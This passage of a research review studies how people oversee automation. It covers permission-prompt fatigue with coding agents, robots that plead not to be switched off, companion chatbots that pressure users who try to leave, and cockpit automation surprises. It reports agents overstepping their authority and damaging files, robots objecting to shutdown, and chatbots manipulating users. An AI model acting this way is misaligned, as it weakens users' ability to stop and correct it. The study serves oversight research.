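A sensible policy of overriding alerts can become automatic. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms make overriding habitual, until clinicians miss alerts that could have prevented harm. Someone who decides to skim relies on noticing the unusual case, which habituation makes less likely. The hospital evidence that frequent alerts cause inattention is thin. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician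 prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses with fewer than 10, but a busy ward could produce both the alerts and the inattention.

### The cost of being held up

Programmers who have to approve commands repeatedly may read them adequately and still hate doing it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). One interviewee who read each request before deciding called the process "exhausting". Another objected that the prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

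People who feel this way often turn off the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62 per cent of users had at some point either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules cover every Python command, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. Turning off prompts removes the check before an action, but it doesn't mean giving up supervision, since experienced users of Claude Code also interrupt it more.

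Turning off approval prompts sometimes leads to damaged files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that missing or poorly informed review by the user played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, which the paper attributes to users facing hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports belong to both groups. Because the paper examines only reports of damage, it can't show how often turning off the prompts causes harm.

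Annoyance is hard to tell from calculation here, because a calculating person would also count delay as a drawback. Habituation is a poor explanation for why someone would take the trouble to change the settings. Commercial agents also give users few options. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, finds that the only alternative to approving actions by hand is often an automated reviewer that the user has little or no control over.

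Most practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey seem to save their attention for riskier requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them, and 21 per cent said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77 per cent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A survey can't test whether they notice such requests when they arrive.

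### A planted command

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code. This figure alone is weak evidence that people have stopped reading the prompts. If 1 per cent of commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. To find out whether people are reading, researchers need to know which commands users should refuse.

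A research vendor working for Anthropic gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, which blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent.

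The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic presents the result as evidence that manual review becomes habitual. The decline over a session fits that account, but about 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, before repetition within the session could have had much effect. They may have already formed the habit from years of other pop-ups, or they may not have understood the command or cared what happened to a test machine. The later decline may not be due to habit either, if testers who got through 50 prompts were faster and less careful to begin with.

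There are good reasons to doubt that real users are this bad. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and Busse and colleagues' participants became more careful when 50 cents was at stake. Some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they pay less attention when an agent is working in an isolated environment, which is reasonable and may be what the testers did. Each tester also saw only one planted command, and it was blatant, so the result is weak evidence of how people handle the borderline commands that a programmer is more likely to meet.

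The comparison with the classifier is also incomplete, because Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, and the PPV calculation shows how much false alarms matter. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also cites a benchmark on which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the agent's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

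Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, as it published the figures when announcing that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans from 14 August 2026. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, recalls that an Anthropic staff member told a conference a month earlier, before the figures came out, that the main risks under auto mode were "far lower than the average human reviewer".

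Among real work sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, the sample consisted of suspicious sessions, and a model did the grading, so the size of the gap between people and the classifier is uncertain. The classifier probably does better than people, since even users four times as good as the testers would catch only 54 per cent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

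### An independent test with fewer prompts

Yan ran the closest independent experiment, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. Together they allowed 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task, or 40 per cent.

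The people in Yan's study refused 60 per cent of the requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. All the obvious differences between the studies would make Yan's participants more likely to read the prompts. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of them contained something to object to, and the session ended after 18 prompts. The decisions also depended more on personal preference than a decision about a destructive command does. Of the 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, and only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

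One of Yan's results counts against the idea that the number of prompts is the main problem. In a second group, a model approved the routine actions and left people with ten prompts, including all seven for excessive actions. People approved 46 per cent of the excessive actions, slightly more than the first group did. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, saw about 11 prompts each, and approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions that reached them.

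Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the study can't rule out fatigue in longer sessions. The third group is also hard to compare with the others, because Yan added participants to it without random assignment and they saw only the kinds of action they had asked to be consulted about. Still, people who see fewer prompts may not read each one properly.

### Why people may read a plan more closely than a command

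Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. It did not test why, so the reasons that follow are inferences.

A single command may not contain what a person needs to judge it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes about agent approvals in general. Copying a file to a shared folder is harmless unless an earlier step put customer records in the file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a short, routine-looking command that runs a set-up script. Approving the command authorises whatever the script contains. A plan at least states what the agent is trying to do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys agent systems and finds that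 plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the typical approval prompt, a raw command on one line, gives the least.

A plan also gives programmers more to disagree with than a command does. It can be safe and still not be what the programmer wants, and unstated preferences are a common reason for correcting an agent. If a large share of plans need changing, reading them is worth the time, whereas reading commands isn't because so few need changing. Plans also come less often than commands and vary more, which should slow habituation. A plan usually arrives before the work has started, so rejecting it doesn't interrupt anything.

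But rejecting a plan is often just a way to request changes, and people who ask for plans may be more careful than those who don't. Users who reject 39 per cent of plans might still miss one dangerous step in the middle of a long plan, where it might be harder to notice than in a prompt of its own. Researchers could test this by placing the same dangerous step, at random, either in a plan or in a single prompt and counting how many people refuse it.

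## Reluctance and guilt when switching off a machine that seems alive

Even after noticing a problem and deciding to act on it, some people find it hard to stop a machine that talks or moves as if it were alive. Researchers have mostly studied this reluctance in laboratory experiments with robots. They measure only whether people will switch off a robot they have just met, and how long they take, when nothing has gone wrong.

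In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable, cat-like face. The robot gave either good or poor advice, and it either asked politely to suggest a move or insisted that it was its turn. Everyone had read beforehand that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter gave the order by walkie-talkie from another room, the robot immediately began to plead. Its speech slowed as the person turned the dial towards "off".

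All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds if it had been clever and agreeable, 17.7 if it had been agreeable but played badly, 15.3 if it had been clever but disagreeable, and 11.8 if it had been neither clever nor agreeable. Each group had only 8 to 11 people and the times varied widely, so the threefold difference between the longest and shortest averages is a rough estimate. The clock also ran during the robot's plea, so someone who merely let it finish its sentence counted as hesitating.

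### Habits learned with people

Bartneck and colleagues interpret the result using the media equation, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's theory that people treat computers and other media much as they treat other people. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, summarise how this is supposed to happen. A few cues, such as speech, interactivity or a role that a person would normally fill, automatically set off social habits. People know that the machine has no feelings, but the cues distract them from that fact. Reeves and Nass think this happens because, for thousands of years, only other people behaved in such a richly social way, so the brain never learned to tell real social cues from imitations.

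Some of the evidence for the theory comes from earlier experiments by Nass and Reeves, in which people gave more help to a computer that had worked hard for them than to one that had not. If people also feel indebted to a robot that helped them win a game, switching it off would seem ungrateful. If the robot objects, switching it off also means overriding what sounds like somebody's wishes.

The media equation is less clear about switching machines off than about favours, because nobody switches off a person. Horstmann and colleagues point out that the nearest equivalents are killing someone and putting someone to sleep, which people feel very differently about. People also have a lifelong habit of switching off electronic devices after using them. The theory therefore makes some reluctance unsurprising but doesn't predict how much.

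Bartneck and colleagues argued that people hesitated because the robot seemed alive, although they never asked anyone whether it did. *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* (Riddoch and Cross, 2021) reports that a later paper acknowledged that this assumption had no empirical basis and was meant to stimulate discussion.

### A robot that objects

Horstmann and colleagues tested the theory on 85 people, nearly all of them students, using a humanoid robot called Nao. Each person spent about ten minutes with the robot, planning a week of activities and then answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot's scripted replies. In one version the robot was sociable and joked that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. In the other it was businesslike, recording each choice and moving on.

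The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that saving the data might take some time and that people could switch off the robot if they liked, an option nobody had mentioned before. The robot stayed silent for 42 people and begged the other 43 not to switch it off, saying it was afraid it would stay dark. Thirteen of the 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42. Whether the robot had been sociable or businesslike made no significant difference to this choice.

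The plea also slowed down people who did switch the robot off. They waited 10.0 seconds on average before first pressing the button, against 4.7 seconds when the robot was silent. The researchers started the clock only after the robot had finished speaking, so listening time doesn't inflate these figures as it did in 2007. The two conversation styles gave very different results:

| Average hesitation | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
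| --- | --- | --- |
| Sociable conversation | 6.19 seconds | 5.05 seconds |
| Businesslike conversation | 14.36 seconds | 4.28 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to hesitate longest when a sociable robot objected. They suggest that an emotional outburst from a businesslike robot clashed with people's impression of it and took time to make sense of, whereas people who had heard about the sociable robot's birthday plans were used to such remarks. This is a reasonable guess, but it would make hesitation a sign of surprise as much as of reluctance. The result also gives the media equation only mixed support, because the robot with more social cues should have been harder to switch off but wasn't.

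The average of 14.36 seconds may be misleading. The standard deviation in that group, which measures how widely the times were spread, was 15.39 seconds. A standard deviation larger than the average usually means that a few very slow people account for much of the total. The times also exclude everyone who left the robot on. If the sociable robot led its most reluctant listeners to leave it on, the recorded times would come from the quicker ones. The two styles did not differ significantly in how many people left the robot on, but only 14 people did, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

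### Liking, stress and other motives

People who had the sociable conversation liked the robot more, and people who liked it more reported more stress afterwards, on a questionnaire with items such as "I am tense". Statisticians call this mediation, because the conversation affects stress through liking. Multiplying the effect of the conversation on liking by the effect of liking on stress gives the size of this indirect effect, 0.083 points on a scale from 1 to 4. This is small, about a fifth of the standard deviation.

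The order of events is also uncertain. The researchers used ratings of liking that people gave after deciding whether to switch the robot off. Someone who felt bad about switching it off might have concluded that she must have liked it.

How much people liked the machine did not explain how long they hesitated. It seems a person can switch off a machine promptly and still feel bad, or hesitate without much distress. Most people in the experiment weren't very troubled. On scales from 1 to 101, participants rated the ease of the decision at 75 on average and their scruples at 39.

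The 14 people who left the robot on explained why, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been given a free choice, which was true because the experimenter had only offered them the option. Two wondered whether the robot would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by what it had said.

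People had some reason to fear making a mistake. Of the 71 who tried to switch the robot off, only 36 managed it on the first attempt, and 11 needed help from the experimenter.

Curiosity may also have delayed some of the people who pressed the button. The robot's objection made people with milder attitudes to robots hesitate longer, but it had no measurable effect on those with strongly negative attitudes. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people keen on technology waited to see what the robot would do next.

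An objection can also give people practical information. The participants had just heard that their data still needed saving, and a machine that asks to stay on might have a technical reason, even if it says it is afraid of the dark. Researchers could test how much of the effect depends on apparent fear by having the same robot object in neutral terms, for example by saying that a file is still open, and counting how many people leave it on.

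### When a person has already given the order

Participants in Horstmann and colleagues' study could leave the robot on without disobeying anyone. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) instead told 106 students to switch off a Nao robot at the end of a session. When the students went to do so, the robot asked them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark. A third of the students left it on.

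Some of these students had supervised the robot during a task by permitting or forbidding its actions, others had worked with it as equals, and a third group had only listened to it tell stories. Being in charge did not make people more likely to follow the original instruction. Őrsi (2024), in *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions*, reports that 34 per cent of the supervisors, 29 per cent of the equals and 36 per cent of the listeners left the robot on, differences small enough to be due to chance. Supervisors who refused the robot's request acted faster than other students who refused it, while supervisors who granted it took longer.

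These shares are close to the 30 per cent in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment. The agreement is partly luck, because only 43 people heard the plea in that experiment and the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 19 and 45 per cent. Őrsi and colleagues also had no silent robot for comparison, so they cannot confirm that nearly everyone would have followed the instruction if the robot had said nothing, though presumably they would have.

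Students who reported more discomfort and tension were more likely to leave the robot on, as were those with more positive attitudes to robots. They answered the questions afterwards, so discomfort may have led them to leave the robot on, or they may have felt uncomfortable because they had just disobeyed the experimenter. Beliefs about the mind may matter too. Őrsi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Spatola in which people who thought of mind and body as separate were more likely to switch off a protesting Nao.

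Őrsi concludes that such behaviour from a robot could confuse many people "in any situation". Two samples of students, who all met the same model of robot and heard much the same sentence, are weak evidence for such a broad claim. He also compares his slowest group's average pause of 45.2 seconds with Horstmann and colleagues' 14.36 seconds, and infers that his tasks made the plea more distracting. But his times, unlike the earlier ones, include people who left the robot on, and they generally took longer to act.

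### What people think about while they hesitate

Riddoch and Cross studied hesitation by interviewing people about it. They introduced 65 adults, aged 18 to 83, to Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall. After about ten minutes of interaction, they handed each person a metal mallet and asked them to hit the robot on the head once, hard. They stopped everyone who stood up to do it, then asked what had been going through their minds.

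Thirty people said they needed time to take in the task, which came after a dull series of questionnaires and computer tests. Twenty-five thought about what the robot cost, and 18 about the mallet, which some had expected to be plastic. Thirteen worried that the robot might react, for instance by screaming or hitting back. Six wondered whether the request was a joke, and seven thought about how to do the most damage.

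Some people also expressed sympathy for the robot or attachment to it, but not always both. Thirty-three people spoke of it as a social presence, or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain, but only 16 felt any connection to it. One person was relieved to be spared the task, and then wondered why it had seemed so much harder than smashing a computer.

Hitting a robot is more drastic than switching it off, and worries about cost should matter less when people only have to press a button. But people would also hesitate at an off switch if the instruction seemed strange or they weren't sure what the experimenter was really testing. In the same experiment, Pepper's lights flashed in time with some people's heartbeats and out of time with others', but this didn't affect how much people liked the robot or how long they hesitated.

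### A robot arm that collapses

People can also react strongly to a machine that, unlike those described so far, has no face or voice. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws by length for about two minutes in front of an industrial robot arm. The arm nodded when they sat down, then leaned and turned as if following their work. A researcher then asked them to press the power switch to keep the arm from overheating.

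For half the students, the robot arm's motors all cut out at once, as they normally do in robots, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm slowly folded up before the motors stopped. The researchers then asked the students to describe the experience, without suggesting that the arm was alive. Seventeen of the 20 who saw the collapse described it in terms of death or something similarly negative, such as "lifeless" or "dying". Only three of the 20 who saw the arm fold up did so, and most of the others said things like "going to sleep".

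These words don't show that anyone believed the arm was alive, since people also say a phone has died. But many of the students also described feelings. In each group, 14 students talked about their response. Of those, 11 reacted negatively in the group that saw the arm collapse, compared with 4 in the group that saw it fold. One student called the collapse "tragic" and "kind of sad". Another disliked even the gentle folding, because the arm had been there with them and then wasn't.

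Students also rated the arm that folded as more likeable (3.84 against 3.49), more animate (3.09 against 2.68) and more intelligent (3.61 against 3.05). The difference in likeability is marginal, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 5 per cent of the time. The evidence for the other two differences is stronger, though not as strong as reported. The paper gives a probability below 1 per cent for each, but its statistics support that only under a one-sided test, which counts differences in one direction. The usual two-sided test gives about 2 per cent for animacy and 1.5 per cent for intelligence.

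Students found the folding arm more lifelike, but switching it off bothered them less. This complicates the idea that people are reluctant to switch off a machine because it seems alive. How alive the arm seemed appears to have mattered less than what students thought the switch did to it. If they saw the fold as the arm going to sleep, they could expect it to wake up again. However, a slow fold takes time that an emergency may not allow.

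Oberlender and Erel interpret their result as evidence that even an industrial robot provokes a social reaction. But their arm greeted students and appeared to take an interest in their screws, which ordinary factory arms don't do. No comparison group worked beside an arm without these gestures, so we can't tell whether the collapse alone would have had the same effect. Some students may also have been upset because they thought they had broken the arm. And because they saw the collapse only after pressing the switch, the experiment measures how they felt about the shutdown, not whether they were reluctant to begin it. A second session would be needed to find out whether students who had seen the arm "die" would be slower to press the switch again.

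### Chatbots that object to a goodbye

Software without a body can still respond when a person tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend, partner or confidant. They first checked whether people say goodbye to the apps, and found farewells in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations in three sets of records, and in more than half of the longest ones.

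The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations with each app, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell and recorded the reply. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay, ranging from 13.5 per cent in Chai to 59 per cent in PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, and including it would lower the average to about 31 per cent. Since the users were simulated, these figures measure how the apps behave, not how people respond.

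De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot the researchers had built. Everyone then had to send a farewell, and the chatbot gave one of six replies chosen at random, five of which came from the apps. People could end the conversation with a prominent button or keep talking for up to ten minutes. The last two columns below come from a sample of 250 people who wrote at least one more message after a manipulative reply.

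| The chatbot's reply | Extra time | Extra messages | Answered politely | Reacted negatively |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | – | – |
| It had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 22% | 4% |
| It described grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 44% | 33% |
| It complained that it had not had an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 39% | 11% |
| It protested that the user was leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 55% | 6% |
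| It existed only for the user and needed them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 54% | 21% |

The most effective reply hinted that the chatbot had something left to say, rather than appealing to sympathy, and everyone in the sample who answered it showed curiosity. The most pitiful reply had the weakest effect on how long people stayed and how many messages they sent, though it still kept them longer than a neutral goodbye. About half of those who answered it were polite, as the media equation would predict. One person who had received repeated emotional pleas assured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

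Other people were annoyed. One person, told that the chatbot existed only for them, replied that it was about to stop existing and added "lol". Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after a manipulative reply, but not why they stayed longer, so it probably led to short retorts. Three-quarters of the people in the sample repeated that they were leaving, so much of the extra conversation came from people who still intended to go.

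De Freitas and colleagues also asked people how guilty they had felt about trying to end the conversation. Neither guilt nor enjoyment accounted for any of the extra engagement. The researchers think guilt may need a closer relationship than people can form in 15 minutes. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the curiosity hook worked just as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. That comparison is not evidence about guilt, which might well grow over months of use.

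Pressure can also backfire. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm scored 74 out of 100 and the needy reply scored 70, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. The curiosity hook did not raise the score, which was 43.

Closing a chat is a milder act than switching off a robot, since the chatbot will still be there the next day. It also differs from stopping an AI agent at work, because a stop button can halt the agent without giving the model a chance to reply. Stopping an agent by typing to it, as Yue tried to do with OpenClaw, is the closest parallel to closing a chat, because the model can answer with a question or an objection. A 40-second delay matters little in a chat, but an agent deleting an inbox could remove many emails in that time.

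### Losing a system for good

People seem to react more strongly when the loss is permanent. De Freitas and colleagues note that users of the companion app Replika reported something like grief when the company removed its erotic roleplay feature, although the app still worked. Oberlender and Erel describe a similar public response to the destruction of hitchBOT, a talking robot that hitchhiked across several countries until vandals wrecked it. People wrote of its "death" and said someone had "murdered" it. In both cases, the people mourning had not made the decision, so they had no reason to hesitate or feel guilty.

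Pausing a system should provoke much less reluctance and guilt, because it keeps its memory and can carry on with the same task. Bartneck said in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* that people hesitate to switch off a robot, particularly if it would lose its memory or personality. His 2007 experiment could not show the effect of that loss, because every participant had read that it would be permanent. None of the later switch-off experiments compared a permanent shutdown with a temporary one. Researchers could easily do this by telling half the participants that the robot will remember them when it comes back on.

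### From student volunteers to work systems

About 70 per cent of the people who heard Horstmann and colleagues' robot plead switched it off anyway, and all of Bartneck and colleagues' participants switched theirs off. In Riddoch and Cross's study, 62 of the 65 people stood up to hit the robot. Of these, 37 said they had done so against their own wishes because they believed the experiment required it, so authority can evidently overcome a good deal of reluctance.

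Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bartneck and other researchers repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies with a robot as the learner. In Milgram's studies, an experimenter orders people to give a learner increasingly severe electric shocks. With the robot, every participant went up to the maximum voltage, compared with 40 per cent in Milgram's version with a human learner. Participants showed compassion for the robot and were uncomfortable, but they did not treat it as they would a person.

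The samples were also young and mostly small. The average age was between 22 and 25 in three of the four experiments where people switched off a robot, and the fourth used only students. Participants were older in two other studies, at about 42 on average, but Riddoch and Cross's study involved hitting a robot and De Freitas and colleagues' involved leaving a chat. None of these experiments tested trained operators switching off a system they use for work.

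These participants also lost no money and put nobody at risk by leaving the Nao robot on, so even slight sympathy or curiosity could be enough to make them spare it. A traveller whose agent is about to book a hotel for the wrong month has a strong reason to stop it. An agent in a browser window also gives fewer social cues than a robot that says it is afraid of the dark, although it does use language, one of the cues on which the media equation is based.

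Experience probably weakens the reaction too. Őrsi recruited only students who had never dealt with a humanoid robot, and each of them heard the plea once. He warns that a pause of many seconds could be dangerous for someone who works with robots, and it could be the first time a robot objects to being switched off. But if people stop noticing security warnings after a few weeks, they may also stop noticing a robot that makes the same plea at the end of every shift.

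## Surprise and confusion when automation stops or changes what it is doing

When automation stops or starts doing something else without an order, the people in charge have to work out what happened, sometimes in seconds. Most of the research on this comes from airline cockpits, where computers can control nearly every part of a normal flight.

### How an automation surprise develops

The term "automation surprise" comes from a 1997 handbook chapter by Sarter, Woods and Billings. In a cockpit, the surprise comes from the autoflight system, the computers that steer the aircraft, hold its altitude and manage its engines.

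The problem starts some time before anyone feels surprised, perhaps when a pilot enters something wrong or the system changes mode by itself. A mode is a setting that determines how the system uses its instructions and sensor readings, for example to hold an altitude or follow a programmed descent. In an indirect mode change, the system switches modes because of an earlier input, its internal logic or outside conditions, without a pilot having just told it to.

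The cockpit display shows the new mode only as a short label. One pilot told Woods and Sarter that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it". Even a pilot who sees the label has to remember what it means and work out what the aircraft will do next. Woods and Sarter therefore distinguish merely available data from data a busy person can easily interpret.

The crew keeps expecting the wrong thing until the aircraft behaves oddly, for example by flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. Most crews discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the display, so they may have too little time to recover. Woods and Sarter conclude that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without having just been given an instruction, the crew's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the system is doing and will do next is weak.

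Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If ice builds up unevenly on the wings, the autopilot may correct for the uneven lift without alerting the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The pilots then take over late and have to handle a disturbance they didn't know about, which Woods and Sarter call a bumpy transfer of control. A human co-pilot would probably have mentioned that the aircraft was getting harder to fly.

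Such problems also tend to arise when the crew is already busy. A crew has more to monitor, discuss and decide as a situation becomes more unusual or hurried, and an awkward interface adds to that work.

### One control with two effects

In a mode error, a person does something that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Barshi, Degani and colleagues describe a deadly example in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*. Several automated systems on the 737 MAX can push the aircraft's nose up or down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. If the autopilot wrongly pushes the nose down, the pilot can pull back on the control column, which trips a switch under the cockpit floor and stops the motor that tilts the stabiliser.

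Boeing added another system to the MAX, called MCAS, that was meant to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling back. The floor switch would have prevented this, so the design disabled the switch whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back therefore stopped the autopilot from wrongly pushing the nose down, but it didn't stop MCAS from doing so. A pilot who felt the nose drop couldn't tell which system was responsible, so he couldn't predict whether pulling back would stop it, although a designer with the full logic could.

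The crew of Lion Air flight 610 did not know that their aircraft had an automated system called MCAS. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it each time with a thumb switch but never mentioned this to his first officer. After 21 activations, he handed over the controls. The first officer did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The captain had concealed the problem by compensating for it, much as an autopilot can. Barshi and colleagues suggest that he may not have been fully conscious of what his thumb was doing, but this can't be confirmed from the cockpit recording.

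### Surprises in ordinary flights

De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise*. They estimated that a pilot experiences about three automation surprises a year, which rarely have serious consequences.

*Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) examined reports that airline crews filed with the US Aviation Safety Reporting System in 2012 and found 234 that described a surprise. In 149 of these (64 per cent), the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially without the crew noticing. This agrees with Woods and Sarter's account of late detection, although pilots may be more likely to report a surprise if it took them off course.

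Pilots' own errors helped trigger 140 of the 213 surprises for which Trippe and Mauro could identify a trigger. In 73 of those 140, the pilot was trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. For example, a pilot told to change route might make a typing mistake, and the crew would be surprised only when the aircraft turned the wrong way.

Sudden stops seem to have different causes. The autopilot disconnected unexpectedly in 11 reports. Of the ten disconnections with a known trigger, pilots caused two, and faults in the autoflight system or other equipment caused eight. The sample is small, but when an autopilot disconnects unexpectedly, the crew may often have to diagnose an equipment problem while flying by hand.

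Where the reports made the response to a surprise clear, crews switched to manual control in 45 per cent of cases and kept the same level of automation in 48 per cent.

### Asking pilots to explain the automation

If surprises come from gaps in mental models, pilots should have trouble explaining what the automation does. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots short descriptions of events in which properly functioning automation had surprised a crew, and asked for as many explanations as they could think of. Each pilot explained three of the five events, including one about take-off that everyone received, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable.

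The researchers accepted an answer if it named an accurate cause, even if it didn't explain how the cause produced the behaviour. The last column below adds the pilots who gave both acceptable and unacceptable answers.

| What the aircraft did | Why | Only acceptable answers | At least one acceptable answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flew through the radio beam that leads to the runway, then turned back towards it | It met the beam at too sharp an angle | 83% | 91% |
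| Kept climbing after the pilot set a lower altitude | It had begun capturing the earlier altitude and no longer responded to new settings | 49% | 58% |
| Climbed straight ahead after take-off when the pilot selected a turn | The autopilot does not turn until it reaches a certain height | 48% | 68% |
| Failed to join the approach to a new runway | The change left a gap in the programmed route, so it held its last heading | 29% | 42% |
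| Missed the altitude limits on a programmed descent | Its position, height and speed made them impossible to meet | 21% | 39% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 19 to 86 per cent, but these figures seem to be numbers of pilots mistaken for percentages. Nineteen of 89 pilots gave only acceptable answers about the descent, and 86 of 178 did so about the take-off.

Mauro and colleagues conclude that pilots' understanding declines as the automation gets more complex. Most pilots could explain why the aircraft overshot the radio beam, because a pilot flying by hand would have the same difficulty. The rules behind the take-off and the altitude change have no equivalent in manual flight. The last two events depend on data and calculations inside the flight computer that pilots can't see.

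Experience didn't seem to help. Captains averaged 9,435 hours in automated aircraft and first officers 2,080, but neither rank nor hours predicted how well a pilot did. Only eight pilots said they knew little about automation. People can apparently operate a system for years, feel reasonably confident about it and still be unable to explain some of what it does, because using a function successfully every day gives them little practice in explaining its failures.

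However, the pilots had only a few sentences to work from, without the displays they would have had in a cockpit, and some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft they flew. The researchers counted blank answers as wrong, so pilots who skipped a question out of lack of interest could have appeared not to know the answer. The researchers ranked the events by complexity when discussing the results, but five events are too few to separate the effect of complexity from that of familiarity or wording.

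Being able to explain the automation's behaviour is also different from expecting it. One pilot may know that the autopilot won't turn just after take-off without knowing why, while another may explain it correctly on paper but forget it in flight. The study didn't measure how often participants were surprised, so it can't show whether those who gave poorer explanations are surprised more often.

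### Startle and surprise

When automation stops abruptly, people may be startled as well as surprised. Startle begins with a reflex. A person blinks, grimaces and raises their shoulders, typically within a tenth of a second of a sudden, intense stimulus. If the threat persists, a stress response follows, with faster breathing and heartbeat. Surprise is slower and depends on what the person expected. According to Inside Science, lightning in a storm can startle a pilot without surprising him, whereas an autopilot that suddenly shuts off can do both.

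Pilots don't always distinguish surprise from startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* cites an analysis of US incident reports from 1994 to 2013, which found 902 reports involving surprise and 134 involving startle. Only 37 per cent of the startle reports included an intense stimulus such as a loud noise. Most of the incidents involved something unexpected, or the absence of something expected, which sounds more like surprise.

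*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a model of how startle and surprise interact. A pilot interprets events through a frame, a structure of knowledge from earlier experience that guides what to expect and what to do. When an observation doesn't fit, the pilot has to adjust the frame or find another one. This takes concentration, which startle and acute stress make harder. On this model, the worst case is an event that both frightens the crew and requires a new explanation. The paper illustrates the model with accidents, which show that it can describe what happened but don't test it.

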